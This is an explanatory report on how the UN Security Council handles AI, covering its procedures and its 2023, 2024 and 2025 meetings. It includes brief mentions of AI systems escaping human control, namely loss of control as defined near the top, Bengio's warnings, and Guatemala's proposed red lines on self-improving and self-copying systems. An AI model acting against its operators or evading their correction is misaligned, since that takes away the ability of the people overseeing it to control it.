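# UN Security Council debates on AI and international peace and security

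## What is the Security Council, and how does a subject come before it?

The United Nations Security Council is a body of fifteen states to which the United Nations Charter of 1945 gives "primary responsibility" for international peace and security. Most items on its agenda concern particular countries and conflicts, but its members also meet on general themes, including artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States the second in December 2024 and South Korea the third in September 2025. In September 2026 the Council heard from the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face about the risk of losing control of AI.

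Speakers at these meetings use the term AI for several different things. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for anything from intelligence analysis and target selection to autonomous weapons. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as through cyber attacks, weapons development or disinformation. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' instructions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The Council mostly works by putting pressure on governments, armed groups and named individuals, so loss of control is harder for it to address than misuse because there may be no culprit.

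### Members and votes

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council (the "P5"). The General Assembly, in which all UN members have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year, and they cannot be re-elected immediately. Of the ten elected members in 2026, Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay until the end of 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Germany misses out as five new countries elected*. The other five are Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe will replace them on 1 January 2027, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe*. A third of the states that heard the AI executives in September 2026 will therefore have left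 the Council before any follow-up in 2027.

Each member has one vote, and any decision needs nine votes in favour. On everything except procedure, Article 27 of the Charter requires those nine to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This gives each of the five permanent members a veto, although the Charter doesn't use that word. The Council counts an abstention or an absence as concurrence, even though the clause, read literally, would require all five to vote yes. A permanent member that dislikes a text can therefore let it through without supporting it. The elected members have some weight because the permanent members need at least four of their votes even when all five agree.

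*The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), by Security Council Report, an independent research group that follows the Council, lists 141 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia, 85 by the United States, 32 by the United Kingdom, 18 by France and 14 by China up to March 2019. Neither France nor the United Kingdom had cast one since 1989. China and Russia still use the veto. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a draft resolution that would have extended the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran, according to the United Nations' *Security Council* news page. Veto tallies leave out drafts that sponsors never put forward because they expect a veto.

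A procedural decision needs nine votes, and permanent members cannot veto it. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) explains that the Council has come to treat three questions as procedural, namely whether to hold a meeting, whether to include an item on the agenda and whom to invite. Members normally settle these questions in private and adopt the agenda without a vote, but they vote if someone objects.

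Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard work on the Council's procedure, count 32 procedural votes from 2000 to August 2025, 19 of them on whether to adopt the agenda, in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (2025). They call adopting the agenda the "chokepoint" because it comes first at every formal meeting, and a member that wants to stop the meeting for any reason can object there. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting on its troop build-up at the Ukrainian border. Ten members voted for the agenda, only Russia and China voted against, and the meeting went ahead. Four years earlier, a proposal to hear the UN's human rights chief on Syria failed with eight votes, one short of the number needed.

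A single permanent member can veto any resolution on AI but cannot prevent the Council from discussing the subject. This partly explains why the Council has discussed AI much more than it has acted on it.

### How a president puts a theme on the programme

The presidency rotates monthly among the members in English alphabetical order. The president chairs the meetings, approves the provisional agenda and plans the month's programme of work. Much of that programme is fixed in advance by the dates when peacekeeping mandates expire and reports are due. The president usually adds one or two events of its own choosing, which diplomats call "signature events".

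The country holding the presidency cannot impose these on its own. Its diplomats consult the other members beforehand, and on the first working day of the month the ambassadors go through the draft programme over breakfast. The process rarely breaks down in public, but it did in September 2018 over a meeting on Nicaragua and in February 2019 over one on Kosovo. Both meetings still took place.

A new theme also needs a place on the agenda. As the Council took up more and more general themes, it gave each its own item, and many of these remained listed although the Council never met on them again. In 2007 the members informally agreed that themes they discussed regularly would keep their own items and the rest would generally go under one broad heading, "Maintenance of international peace and security". Belgium was the first to use it, on 25 June 2007, for a meeting on natural resources and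 conflict. *Use of the 'umbrella' item 'Maintenance of international peace and security'* (Sievers and Daws, 2022) explains that the Council formally adopts only the broad heading. The president usually lists the actual topic beneath it, along with a concept note, in which the convening member sets out the purpose of the meeting and the questions for discussion.

Climate change, pandemics, food insecurity and cybersecurity have all come before the Council this way. The permanent members were sceptical of thematic debates at first but have since become keen to hold them. According to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the United States held two in March 2026, when First Lady Melania Trump chaired one on children, technology and education in conflict and Energy Secretary Chris Wright chaired the other on energy and critical minerals.

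The UN Security Council has discussed AI without making it a separate item on its agenda. The *Summary statement by the Secretary-General* (2025), the official list of matters before the Council, had 65 entries in June 2025, including children and armed conflict, small arms, and women and peace and security. AI was not listed, although the Council had by then held two formal meetings on it. This makes it much easier for a Council president to hold a discussion on AI, because governments that doubt the subject belongs permanently on the agenda can take part without conceding that it does.

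The drawback is that the Council has no obligation to return to the subject. A peacekeeping mission returns to the programme when its mandate expires, whereas AI returns when a member decides to use its presidency to raise it. Giving AI its own agenda item would not be enough to change this, because the Council deletes any item it has not considered at a formal meeting for three calendar years, unless a UN member asks to keep it.

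### Meetings, on and off the record

The president also proposes the format. The Council's guide to its working methods, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), known to diplomats as "Note 507", sets out the options. A briefing is a public meeting at which invited speakers address the Council and its members may then make statements. In a debate, states outside the Council may also take part if they have a particular stake in the matter. In an open debate, any UN member outside the Council may ask to speak. Briefings are by far the most common. During Malta's presidency in April 2024, 22 of the 29 public meetings were briefings and two were open debates, according to the Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024). All public meetings have a verbatim record, so readers can compare what a government said about AI in different years.

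Members can also meet informally. An informal interactive dialogue is a closed conversation between the Council and one or more outside states, organisations or other invited speakers, chaired by the Council's president. The format dates from February 2009, when the African Union and the Arab League wanted to discuss the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Sudan's president and some members opposed a formal meeting. These dialogues tend to deal with a specific situation, so they are less suited to a general theme like AI.

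Arria-formula meetings are even less formal. In March 1992, a Bosnian Croat priest, Jozo Zovko, wanted to tell the Council about the violence he had witnessed in Bosnia, but no existing format allowed him to do so privately. Venezuela's ambassador, Diego Arria, invited his colleagues to hear Zovko over coffee in the delegates' lounge. One or more members can now convene such a meeting without the agreement of the rest, and those who object can stay away. The meetings produce no official record or decision. Members can also use the format as a fallback. When the 2018 vote on the Syria briefing failed, the human rights chief spoke at a hastily arranged Arria-formula meeting straight afterwards. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Albania and the United Arab Emirates convened one on AI in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea convened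 another in April 2025.

### What a meeting can produce

Many meetings end with no text at all. When members do want to speak or act as a Council, they have three main instruments.

| Output | Who must agree | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | At least nine members, with no permanent member voting against | Yes, where the Council "decides" something; where it "calls upon" states, it is making a recommendation |
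| Presidential statement | All fifteen members, by consensus | It is a formal decision of the Council, but states do not generally treat it as creating legal duties |
| Press statement | All fifteen members | No; it is not a decision of the Council |

A resolution can be binding because all UN members agree, under Article 25 of the Charter, to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. One resolution can contain both binding and non-binding paragraphs, and lawyers argue about which are which. The International Court of Justice held in 1971, in a case on South Africa's presence in Namibia, that whether a paragraph is binding depends on its wording, the discussions behind the text, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and other circumstances.

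A resolution can pass even if several elected members object and a permanent member dislikes it but abstains. A presidential statement is weaker but in one respect harder to get, because all fifteen members must consent to it. An elected member such as Panama can block it as easily as a permanent member such as China, so drafters need wording that every government will tolerate.

The Council's powers in a resolution come largely from two chapters of the Charter. Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, lets the Council investigate a situation, urge the parties to negotiate and recommend terms, but mostly does not let it compel anyone. Chapter VII contains the enforcement powers. To use them, the Council must first find under Article 39 that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. It can then impose measures short of force, such as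 sanctions, under Article 41, or authorise military action under Article 42. Whether AI could count as a "threat to the peace" is a legal question with a long history of precedents involving other threats.

### How South Korea framed its debate

South Korea's meeting of 24 September 2025 is an example of this process. In late August, Security Council Report still expected a high-level briefing, but by 19 September the meeting had become an open debate, which South Korea described as the Council's first on AI. Jihoon Cha, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, announced it to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 19 September 2025* (Cha, 2025) and attached a concept note of about three pages. The country's president, Lee Jae Myung, was to chair the debate, and the formal item was the usual one, "Maintenance of international peace and security".

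South Korea used much of the note to argue that AI falls within the Council's remit. It called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", useful for peacekeeping and early warning but equally for disinformation, cyber attacks and the design of new weapons of mass destruction. It said the Council had a role "in particular" where the use or misuse of AI affects the Council's existing work, and could draw attention to risks that other UN bodies might miss. This was presumably meant for the governments that, as Security Council Report had noted, would rather leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums.

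South Korea then posed four questions for speakers. It asked how states could use AI to advance peace, and how the Council could help ensure that the use of AI in peace operations and conflict prevention complied with international law. It also asked which risks of misuse were most urgent, and how the Council could support work on AI under way elsewhere. None of the questions was about loss of control, and the closest reference in the note was a passing one to "unintended consequences". Speakers could still raise subjects outside the note, and one of the three briefers on Cha's list was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who heads the research organisation LawZero. The others were the Secretary-General and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University.

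South Korea asked speakers to keep to three minutes, instead of the five recommended in Note 507, so that as many countries as possible could speak. It described the aim of the meeting as an exchange of views and a "shared understanding" of AI's opportunities and challenges, and its note contained no draft text for the Council to adopt.

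## What happened at the first debate on AI in July 2023?

The Council met on the morning of 18 July 2023 for a little over two hours. James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, chaired. The United Kingdom had chosen a broad theme and prepared a short concept note but no draft text, and South Korea followed the same pattern for its debate two years later. Three guests spoke first: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Only Council members spoke after them, because the meeting was formally a briefing, although Guterres called it a debate. The members' statements are in the official transcript, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

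### Why Britain called the meeting

The British government was campaigning on AI in 2023. It published a white paper on regulating AI in March, and in June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the Council meeting as part of the same campaign. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said in an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that Britain wanted "a serious discussion".

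At the start of July, Security Council Report expected the outside speakers to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. Clark and Zeng replaced them, so the Council still heard from one Western AI company and one speaker from China.

Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador, set out the debate's purpose in a concept note attached to her *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). She divided the note about evenly between AI's uses and its dangers. She wrote that AI could monitor ceasefires in real time, make mine clearance more accurate and help the UN refugee agency predict where people would flee. AI could also help people carry out cyber attacks, spread disinformation and design weapons of mass destruction. She mentioned in one sentence experts' warnings that more general AI,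 "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity.

Woodward's suggestions for the Council were modest. Members could promote AI in peacekeeping, give outside experts a platform and affirm the importance of international cooperation. They could also take account of AI when writing mandates and resolutions, which was the only suggestion that would have changed the Council's decisions.

Cleverly made a stronger case for discussing AI in the Council. He said that AI "will affect the work of the Council" because it could upset the balance between nuclear powers, blur responsibility for killing on the battlefield and help states or armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. His four principles were that AI should be open, meaning that it supports freedom and democracy; responsible, meaning that it is consistent with human rights and the rule of law; secure, meaning that it is safe and predictable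 by design; and resilient, so that the public can trust it and critical systems stay protected. China and Russia were unlikely to support a principle that ties AI to democracy.

### What the three guests told the Council

Guterres spoke first and asked for the most. He warned that terrorists, criminals and governments could use AI to kill on a huge scale, and that AI systems could malfunction or cause accidents. He thought AI would be harder to govern than nuclear, chemical or biological materials because powerful models were already available to the public and could be moved around the world almost without trace, and because private companies led the field to a degree rarely seen in other strategic technologies.

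Secretary-General António Guterres set out his main requests in the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023). He wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war. Such weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. He also urged governments to agree that humans must never give up control over nuclear weapons.

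Guterres also welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named three possible models. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews research but does not regulate. Guterres did not choose among them, but he wanted the new body to "establish and administer" monitoring and governance that governments had agreed on, which is a much larger role than reviewing research.

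He addressed nearly all of this to the UN's members in general. He asked the Council itself to "exercise leadership" and show the way towards common measures on transparency, accountability and oversight, but he did not propose a particular decision.

Clark's main point was that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He said only companies had the computers, data and money to build the most powerful systems, and he expected that to continue. He saw two sources of danger, misuse and unpredictability. A system that helps a scientist understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon. The systems were unpredictable because their developers did not understand how they worked, and he compared this to building engines without knowing the science of combustion. Users kept finding abilities that the developers had not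 expected, and faults might not show up until after release.

He added that a few competing firms controlled the technology, which he thought made it fragile. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that anyone can buy and that gets cheaper and better over time, giving political influence to whoever sells it.

Clark proposed testing as the remedy. In July 2023 there were no agreed standards for checking the most advanced models for dangerous abilities or safety flaws, so companies knew far more about their products than governments did. He warned that regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and no means of measurement. Such regulation would cover Clark's own company, but his advice also implied that governments should become able to check what companies like his told them.

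Zeng, giving his personal view, argued that existing AI systems process information without understanding it, so people could not trust them to make decisions. He wanted humans to make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons and to keep effective control of every weapon that uses AI. He added that this control would mean little if an operator had more information than a person can handle. He also opposed using AI to automate negotiations between countries, because it might exploit weaknesses such as distrust.

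He then told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. This was consistent with his earlier point that the systems understand nothing, because a system could exploit human weaknesses without knowing what life and death are, and nobody had yet found a defence against that. In the long term, people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and he thought a solution might take decades.

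Zeng made the most specific proposal for the Council itself, suggesting that it consider setting up a working group on AI where experts could study the dangers and advise members. None of the fifteen members, including China, took up the idea in their statements.

### The other four permanent members

Jeffrey DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States, said the Council already had experience with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. He warned that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He named no country but presumably had China in mind, among others. He promoted a political declaration, which the United States had proposed earlier that year, to keep military AI accountable to a human chain of command. He also welcomed further Council discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or armed groups that misuse AI. No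 other permanent member came as close to suggesting that the Council might act. American policy has changed considerably since then.

Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, presented five principles:

- **Ethics first:** AI should serve people, and each country should be free to build a system of governance that suits its own conditions.
- **Safety and control:** people must be able to press "the pause button at critical moments".
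- **Fairness:** developing countries should have equal access to the technology and a larger say in governing it.
- **Openness:** countries should cooperate across borders and avoid "exclusive clubs".
- **Peaceful use:** no country should use AI to seek military dominance.

Zhang's best-known remark concerned the first of these principles. He said that regulation should prevent AI "from running away from us like a wild horse". He also accused "certain developed countries" of blocking others' technological progress to preserve their own dominance, probably referring to American controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

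Zhang was more open than Russia to a role for the Council. He thought it could study how AI affects conflicts, and he reminded members that China had hosted an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in 2021.

Russia made the only sustained case against holding the meeting. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us" and that Britain's note gave no concrete reason to link AI with international peace and security. He wanted specialists to identify the risks first, which he thought would probably take years, and warned that the Council would only duplicate work under way elsewhere. As evidence, he read out an AI system's answer on whether AI threatened peace. It stated that AI "can pose certain threats" and described cyber weapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy concluded that the connection was "somewhat artificial"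 and that AI agreed with him, which seems inconsistent with the answer he had just read.

His more substantial objections were to any supranational body overseeing AI and to any attempt by one country to impose its rules on another. He accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies and said the main danger came from Western governments that misused AI. He also argued that governments had fallen behind private companies and should now take the lead in regulation, a view close to Clark's.

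Nicolas de Rivière, the French ambassador, was most worried about cheap, mass-produced disinformation. He cited campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic and those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. He called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" for setting standards but did not say how much of that work the Council should do.

### What the elected members added

Several elected members went further than the permanent five in asking for rules. Ecuador wanted a binding international framework for AI and a ban on autonomous weapons that humans could not adequately control. Malta also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and offered to help write common standards for responsible use. Gabon wanted the UN to develop regulations with ways of checking compliance. The United Arab Emirates asked for agreed rules but warned that rigid ones would hold back innovation, especially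 in emerging economies.

Mozambique said governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The United Nations' press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, omits that condition and reports Mozambique as saying that such evidence already existed.

Ghana proposed that states voluntarily share information about their military AI systems to reduce the chance of an unintended war. Japan was more interested in using AI to improve the UN's work, including the Council's decision-making and sanctions monitoring.

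Loss of control came up more than members would have expected from Woodward's note. Zeng and Zhang both raised it, and Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said some models already had abilities that their creators could neither understand nor control. Ecuador's ambassador brought up what researchers call the alignment problem, which he described as ensuring that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". Albania's ambassador mentioned warnings about the end of civilisation, though he called the people who made them "more alarmist". Most of the discussion was still about people using AI to cause harm.

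### Where members agreed and disagreed

All fifteen speakers saw both benefits and dangers in AI. Many wanted humans to remain responsible for the use of weapons, and many hoped to use AI for early warning or to protect peacekeepers. Nobody argued that governments should leave the subject entirely to companies or keep it out of the UN.

The speakers disagreed about how binding any rules should be and whether a new international body should oversee them. Guterres hoped for a body with monitoring powers, but Russia opposed supranational oversight. The American declaration on military AI was much weaker than the bans that Ecuador and Malta wanted.

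As Security Council Report had predicted, members also disagreed about whether the Council was the right forum. Brazil's ambassador made a more careful version of Russia's objection, arguing that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that it would be premature to treat it mainly as a matter of peace and security. He thought the General Assembly was better suited to a long discussion. Ghana agreed that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", since other countries had an equal stake in the result.

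Malta, Switzerland and Albania wanted the Council to do more. Malta's ambassador said the Council had an "important anticipatory role" and a duty to watch developments closely. Switzerland's ambassador agreed that it should monitor AI before AI became a threat, and Albania's ambassador saw a role for the Council in assessing risks.

Only Russia's position differed greatly from the others. Brazil accepted that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, while Switzerland thought the Council should take guidance from the General Assembly on the law. No member proposed that the Council itself write general rules for AI. Brazil and Switzerland disagreed mainly about whether the Council should follow the subject regularly or wait for an incident. The working group Zeng suggested would have been one way to follow it regularly.

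### What came of the requests

The Council adopted no text on AI that morning, only its agenda, and no member put forward a draft. Security Council Report had expected no outcome. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council for 2023* (2024) records 50 resolutions and six presidential statements for the year, none of them from this meeting.

Guterres promised that a new advisory board would report on options for governing AI by the end of 2023. The board published an interim report that December and a final one in September 2024. He also hoped that the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders planned for 2024, would decide many of the questions he had raised. The leaders who met that September agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

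In 2023 Guterres asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They missed that deadline and have not started negotiations, which ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says were only due to begin by then. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts another two years to draft an agreement and left open whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

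## How did the Council return to AI in 2024 and 2025?

After the British meeting, seventeen months passed before another member used its presidency to raise AI. In the meantime, Albania and the United Arab Emirates convened an informal Arria-formula meeting in December 2023, which dealt with AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation, according to Security Council Report. This topic was much narrower than Britain's and closer to the Council's daily work, because false rumours can put peacekeepers in danger. Both conveners were elected members in the last weeks of their terms, so neither could follow up from inside the Council.

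### The American meeting of December 2024

The United States convened the second formal meeting on 19 December 2024 as one of the signature events of its Council presidency. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, a month before Donald Trump's new administration took office. Security Council Report wrote the day before that the concept note presented the meeting as building on earlier discussions.

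Guterres briefed the Council again, along with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. LeCun was chief AI scientist at the research laboratory of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, and this was the second time the Council had heard from an American AI company. In 2023 Clark had warned that developers did not understand their own systems, and Zeng had spoken of human extinction. LeCun, by contrast, was one of the best-known critics of such fears. He had argued for years that existing systems were far from human intelligence and that engineers could design more capable ones to remain under human control. Li, a professor at Stanford University and co-director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI, was best known in policy debates for arguing that universities and governments need enough computing power to do research that companies would otherwise dominate.

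Guterres was more worried than LeCun. He said AI was developing faster than people's ability to govern it and threatened human control over weapons. He wanted governments to agree quickly on "international guard-rails". The UN press summary of the meeting, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, reports that speakers called for a UN framework to prevent a patchwork of competing rules, while Russia warned against rules led by the West.

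The United Nations' *9821st meeting* (2024), the official record, lists Foreign Minister Gabriela Sommerfeld among the representatives for Ecuador, then an elected member of the Council. Nine months later, when Ecuador was no longer a member, she spoke at the South Korean debate and reminded the Council of Ecuador's 2024 position that AI must develop in line with the UN Charter, the laws of war and human rights.

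The meeting produced no agreed text. Five days later, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI and asked the Secretary-General for a report. Governments that thought the Assembly was the better place to address AI could now cite this resolution.

### The informal meeting of April 2025

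Greece, France and South Korea convened the next Arria-formula meeting on 4 April 2025, with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors. The topic was how to use "safe, inclusive, and trustworthy AI" to maintain peace. According to Security Council Report, most participating Council members welcomed further discussion, and several wanted peacekeeping missions to use AI for early warning and for countering false information.

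One member, which Security Council Report does not name, suggested that the Council as a whole could periodically review new technologies and consider what to do about the threats they pose, as it has sometimes told its committees to do. This would have given AI a regular place in the Council's work without a new agenda item. Another member stressed that AI must not become a means of interfering in other countries' internal affairs or social systems. This was probably China, whose Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 uses almost the same words.

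### Seventy-six countries in three days

South Korea's open debate began on the afternoon of 24 September 2025, during the week when world leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. Because of that timing, the speakers at the first sitting included six presidents, among them Lee Jae Myung, who chaired it, and the prime ministers of Greece, Fiji and the Netherlands. South Korea had asked speakers about AI's uses, its misuse and the Council's role.

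*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, records speeches by all fifteen members and eleven other states that afternoon. So many speakers were still waiting after three hours that Lee suspended the meeting until the next day. The transcript for 25 September lists another forty states, as well as the European Union, the Holy See and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The transcript for 26 September adds ten more states and Interpol, bringing the total to 76 countries, more than a third of the UN's members. Some also spoke for others. Iceland, for example, gave a joint statement for the five Nordic countries.

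The size of the debate was partly a response to the objection that fifteen countries should not decide the world's approach to AI. But the 61 states from outside the Council had no vote, and most speakers read out prepared statements, many of them largely about their countries' AI strategies. So many called AI a "double-edged sword" that the UN's press summary of the first day, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, opens with the phrase. Some states also raised existing disputes. Malaysia demanded action against Israel over its use of AI in Gaza, Israel complained that others had politicised the debate, and Pakistan spoke again at the end to answer India.

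### What Guterres, Bengio and Choi argued

Guterres set out four priorities. He wanted humans to keep control over the use of force, and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. He asked for consistent rules covering AI systems from design to decommissioning, and for governments, platforms and the media to work together against AI-generated deception in conflicts. He also wanted richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to computing power and training.

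In 2023 Guterres was still hoping for a new UN body. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed the details of two, which world leaders had promised the year before. One is a scientific panel of forty experts, who serve for three years and publish an annual report. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which governments discuss that report. These are closer to the climate panel Guterres had mentioned in 2023 than to the nuclear inspectorate. He now urged governments to nominate good experts, fund the work, and start a separate process on military AI that is open to all countries. As in 2023, he directed most of his requests to governments in general and proposed no specific decision for the Council.

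Yoshua Bengio, speaking by video link, was much more alarmed than his old colleague LeCun had been. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio said that AI systems had been improving faster than even experts like him expected, and that companies had started to use AI to speed up AI research. If this continued, he said, some systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He also said that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" or that will always follow instructions.

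Bengio argued that these two premises led to three dangers, all described in the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than a hundred experts that he chairs. A few companies or countries might use very capable AI to gain overwhelming economic or military power. Criminals and terrorists might use it for cyber attacks, disinformation or chemical and biological weapons. People might lose control of the systems altogether, perhaps irreversibly. He argued that governments should plan for outcomes like the last one "even if their probability is small", because the harm would be so great.

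The argument depends heavily on the trend, and Bengio admitted that he could not predict the future. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, who spoke soon afterwards, said AI was "neither artificial nor intelligent" because it only had knowledge that people had gathered and it hallucinated all the time. Unreliable systems can still be dangerous, and she concluded that connecting them to weapons would end badly.

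Bengio's most useful point for diplomats was that governments that distrust each other will not accept limits on AI unless they can check that others are keeping to them, as inspectors do with nuclear material. Researchers were working on ways to do this through software and the hardware that AI runs on, and Bengio referred members to a paper on the subject by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers. He wanted governments to fund much more of this work and to see clearly what companies were building. He also mentioned that he and about 200 others, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, had called that week for international "red lines" that no AI developer may cross. His non-profit, LawZero, was trying to build an AI that could act as a check on other AIs.

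Yejin Choi, who works at the same Stanford institute as Li, was more concerned about who gets to build AI. She said the field had put most of its money and effort into training ever larger models with more data and computing power, which only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford. She thought this narrowed both the science and the range of people who could shape it. Children learn common sense by observing the world, without reading vast amounts of internet text, so she believed researchers could find ways to build capable models with less data and computing power. She also said that leading models worked worse in many languages other than English and reflected narrow cultural assumptions, and that developers could not fix these problems by patching a finished product.

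Choi asked governments to fund risky long-term research, to share data and computing power with universities and poorer countries, and to pay for fellowships and exchanges. The requests are sensible, but the Council does not fund research, and she said little about what it should do.

Bengio and Choi both worried about a few companies holding too much power, but their remedies conflict to some extent, a problem neither discussed. If small, cheap models become as capable as today's largest ones, far more people will be able to misuse them, and inspectors will find it harder to keep track of the hardware.

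Many governments were closer to Choi's view. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18% of the world's population but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. The Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted a system for tracing the minerals used in AI hardware. Its minister said that seizing such minerals was one aim of the war in her country, which the Council has dealt with for many years. Few other speakers in the debate tried to connect the AI industry to a particular conflict.

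### What governments wanted the Council to do

The easiest requests to meet were for information. Pirc Musar asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on developments in AI that affect peace and security. Any president of the Council can invite him to give one, but regular briefings require either a text that the members agree on or a series of willing presidents. Mohamud wanted regular monitoring of new AI threats, and Sierra Leone called for a worldwide survey of how armed forces use AI, since hardly anyone had reliable data. Burundi suggested an international group of experts on AI's risks to peace and security, similar to the working group Zeng had proposed in 2023, but did not say that the group should belong to the Council.

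Other speakers wanted the Council to use AI, or take account of it, in work it was already doing. Guyana's foreign minister, Hugh Todd, said parties to conflicts were using AI to evade UN sanctions and undermine ceasefire talks. He thought the Council should use AI to detect sanctions violations and monitor ceasefires, and should write rules on AI into peacekeeping mandates. Denmark described how missions could combine data from satellites, drones and sensors to track troop movements, with automatic alerts replacing manual reports. Portugal asked for practical guides to AI in conflicts and for missions to be equipped to respond to disinformation. The Council could do most of this through its ordinary mandates, where the dispute over who should govern AI matters less.

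A smaller group wanted the Council to set or enforce rules:

- **Guatemala** suggested that it consider "red lines" for AI development. Its examples were systems that improve themselves, systems that copy themselves without human help, and systems that assist in making weapons of mass destruction.
- **Morocco** suggested following the approach of resolution 1540, under which all states must keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could do something similar for dangerous AI capabilities.
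- **Lithuania** called for targeted sanctions on those who misuse AI to threaten international peace. The Council already uses such measures, mainly travel bans and asset freezes, against named people and organisations.
- **Poland** thought the Council could take the lead in writing rules on AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people.
- **Panama** wanted it to promote international standards and independent audits of AI systems.

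Of these five, only Panama had a vote. Guatemala's proposal was the most radical, because two of its three examples concern what developers build, whether or not anyone intends harm. It was also the closest any government came to acting on Bengio's warning. Lithuania's would be the simplest to put into practice, but the Council would have to identify a culprit that no permanent member was willing to protect.

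Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, focused on crisis management. He thought an incident involving AI could lead countries to misread each other's intentions and escalate into open conflict. He said the Council should therefore take a broader view of what counts as a threat to peace, and he could not rule out a role for it in coordinating the response. In the meantime, it could be a place for governments to build confidence and share experience. Brazil had similarly accepted in 2023 that the Council should be ready to respond to AI incidents, but Singapore wanted it to prepare in advance.

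### The objections

Russia again questioned whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate, and the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI. Several countries without a veto had narrower doubts. Brazil said the General Assembly "remains the appropriate forum for international policymaking in this area". India wanted countries to negotiate arms control in bodies where all of them take part, such as the UN Disarmament Commission, and warned against stigmatising the technology. Mexico and Switzerland saw a use for the Council's discussions, as long as they did not duplicate work elsewhere.

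The objection about duplication had become stronger since 2023. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview of the meeting, lists a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, the Assembly's resolution on military AI, and the new panel and dialogue. A working group on cyber security had also just finished its work. Much of what speakers asked for, including a treaty on autonomous weapons and help for developing countries, already had a forum. But no other UN body can meet the requests for binding sanctions on those who misuse AI or for decisions on what a peacekeeping mission may do with it.

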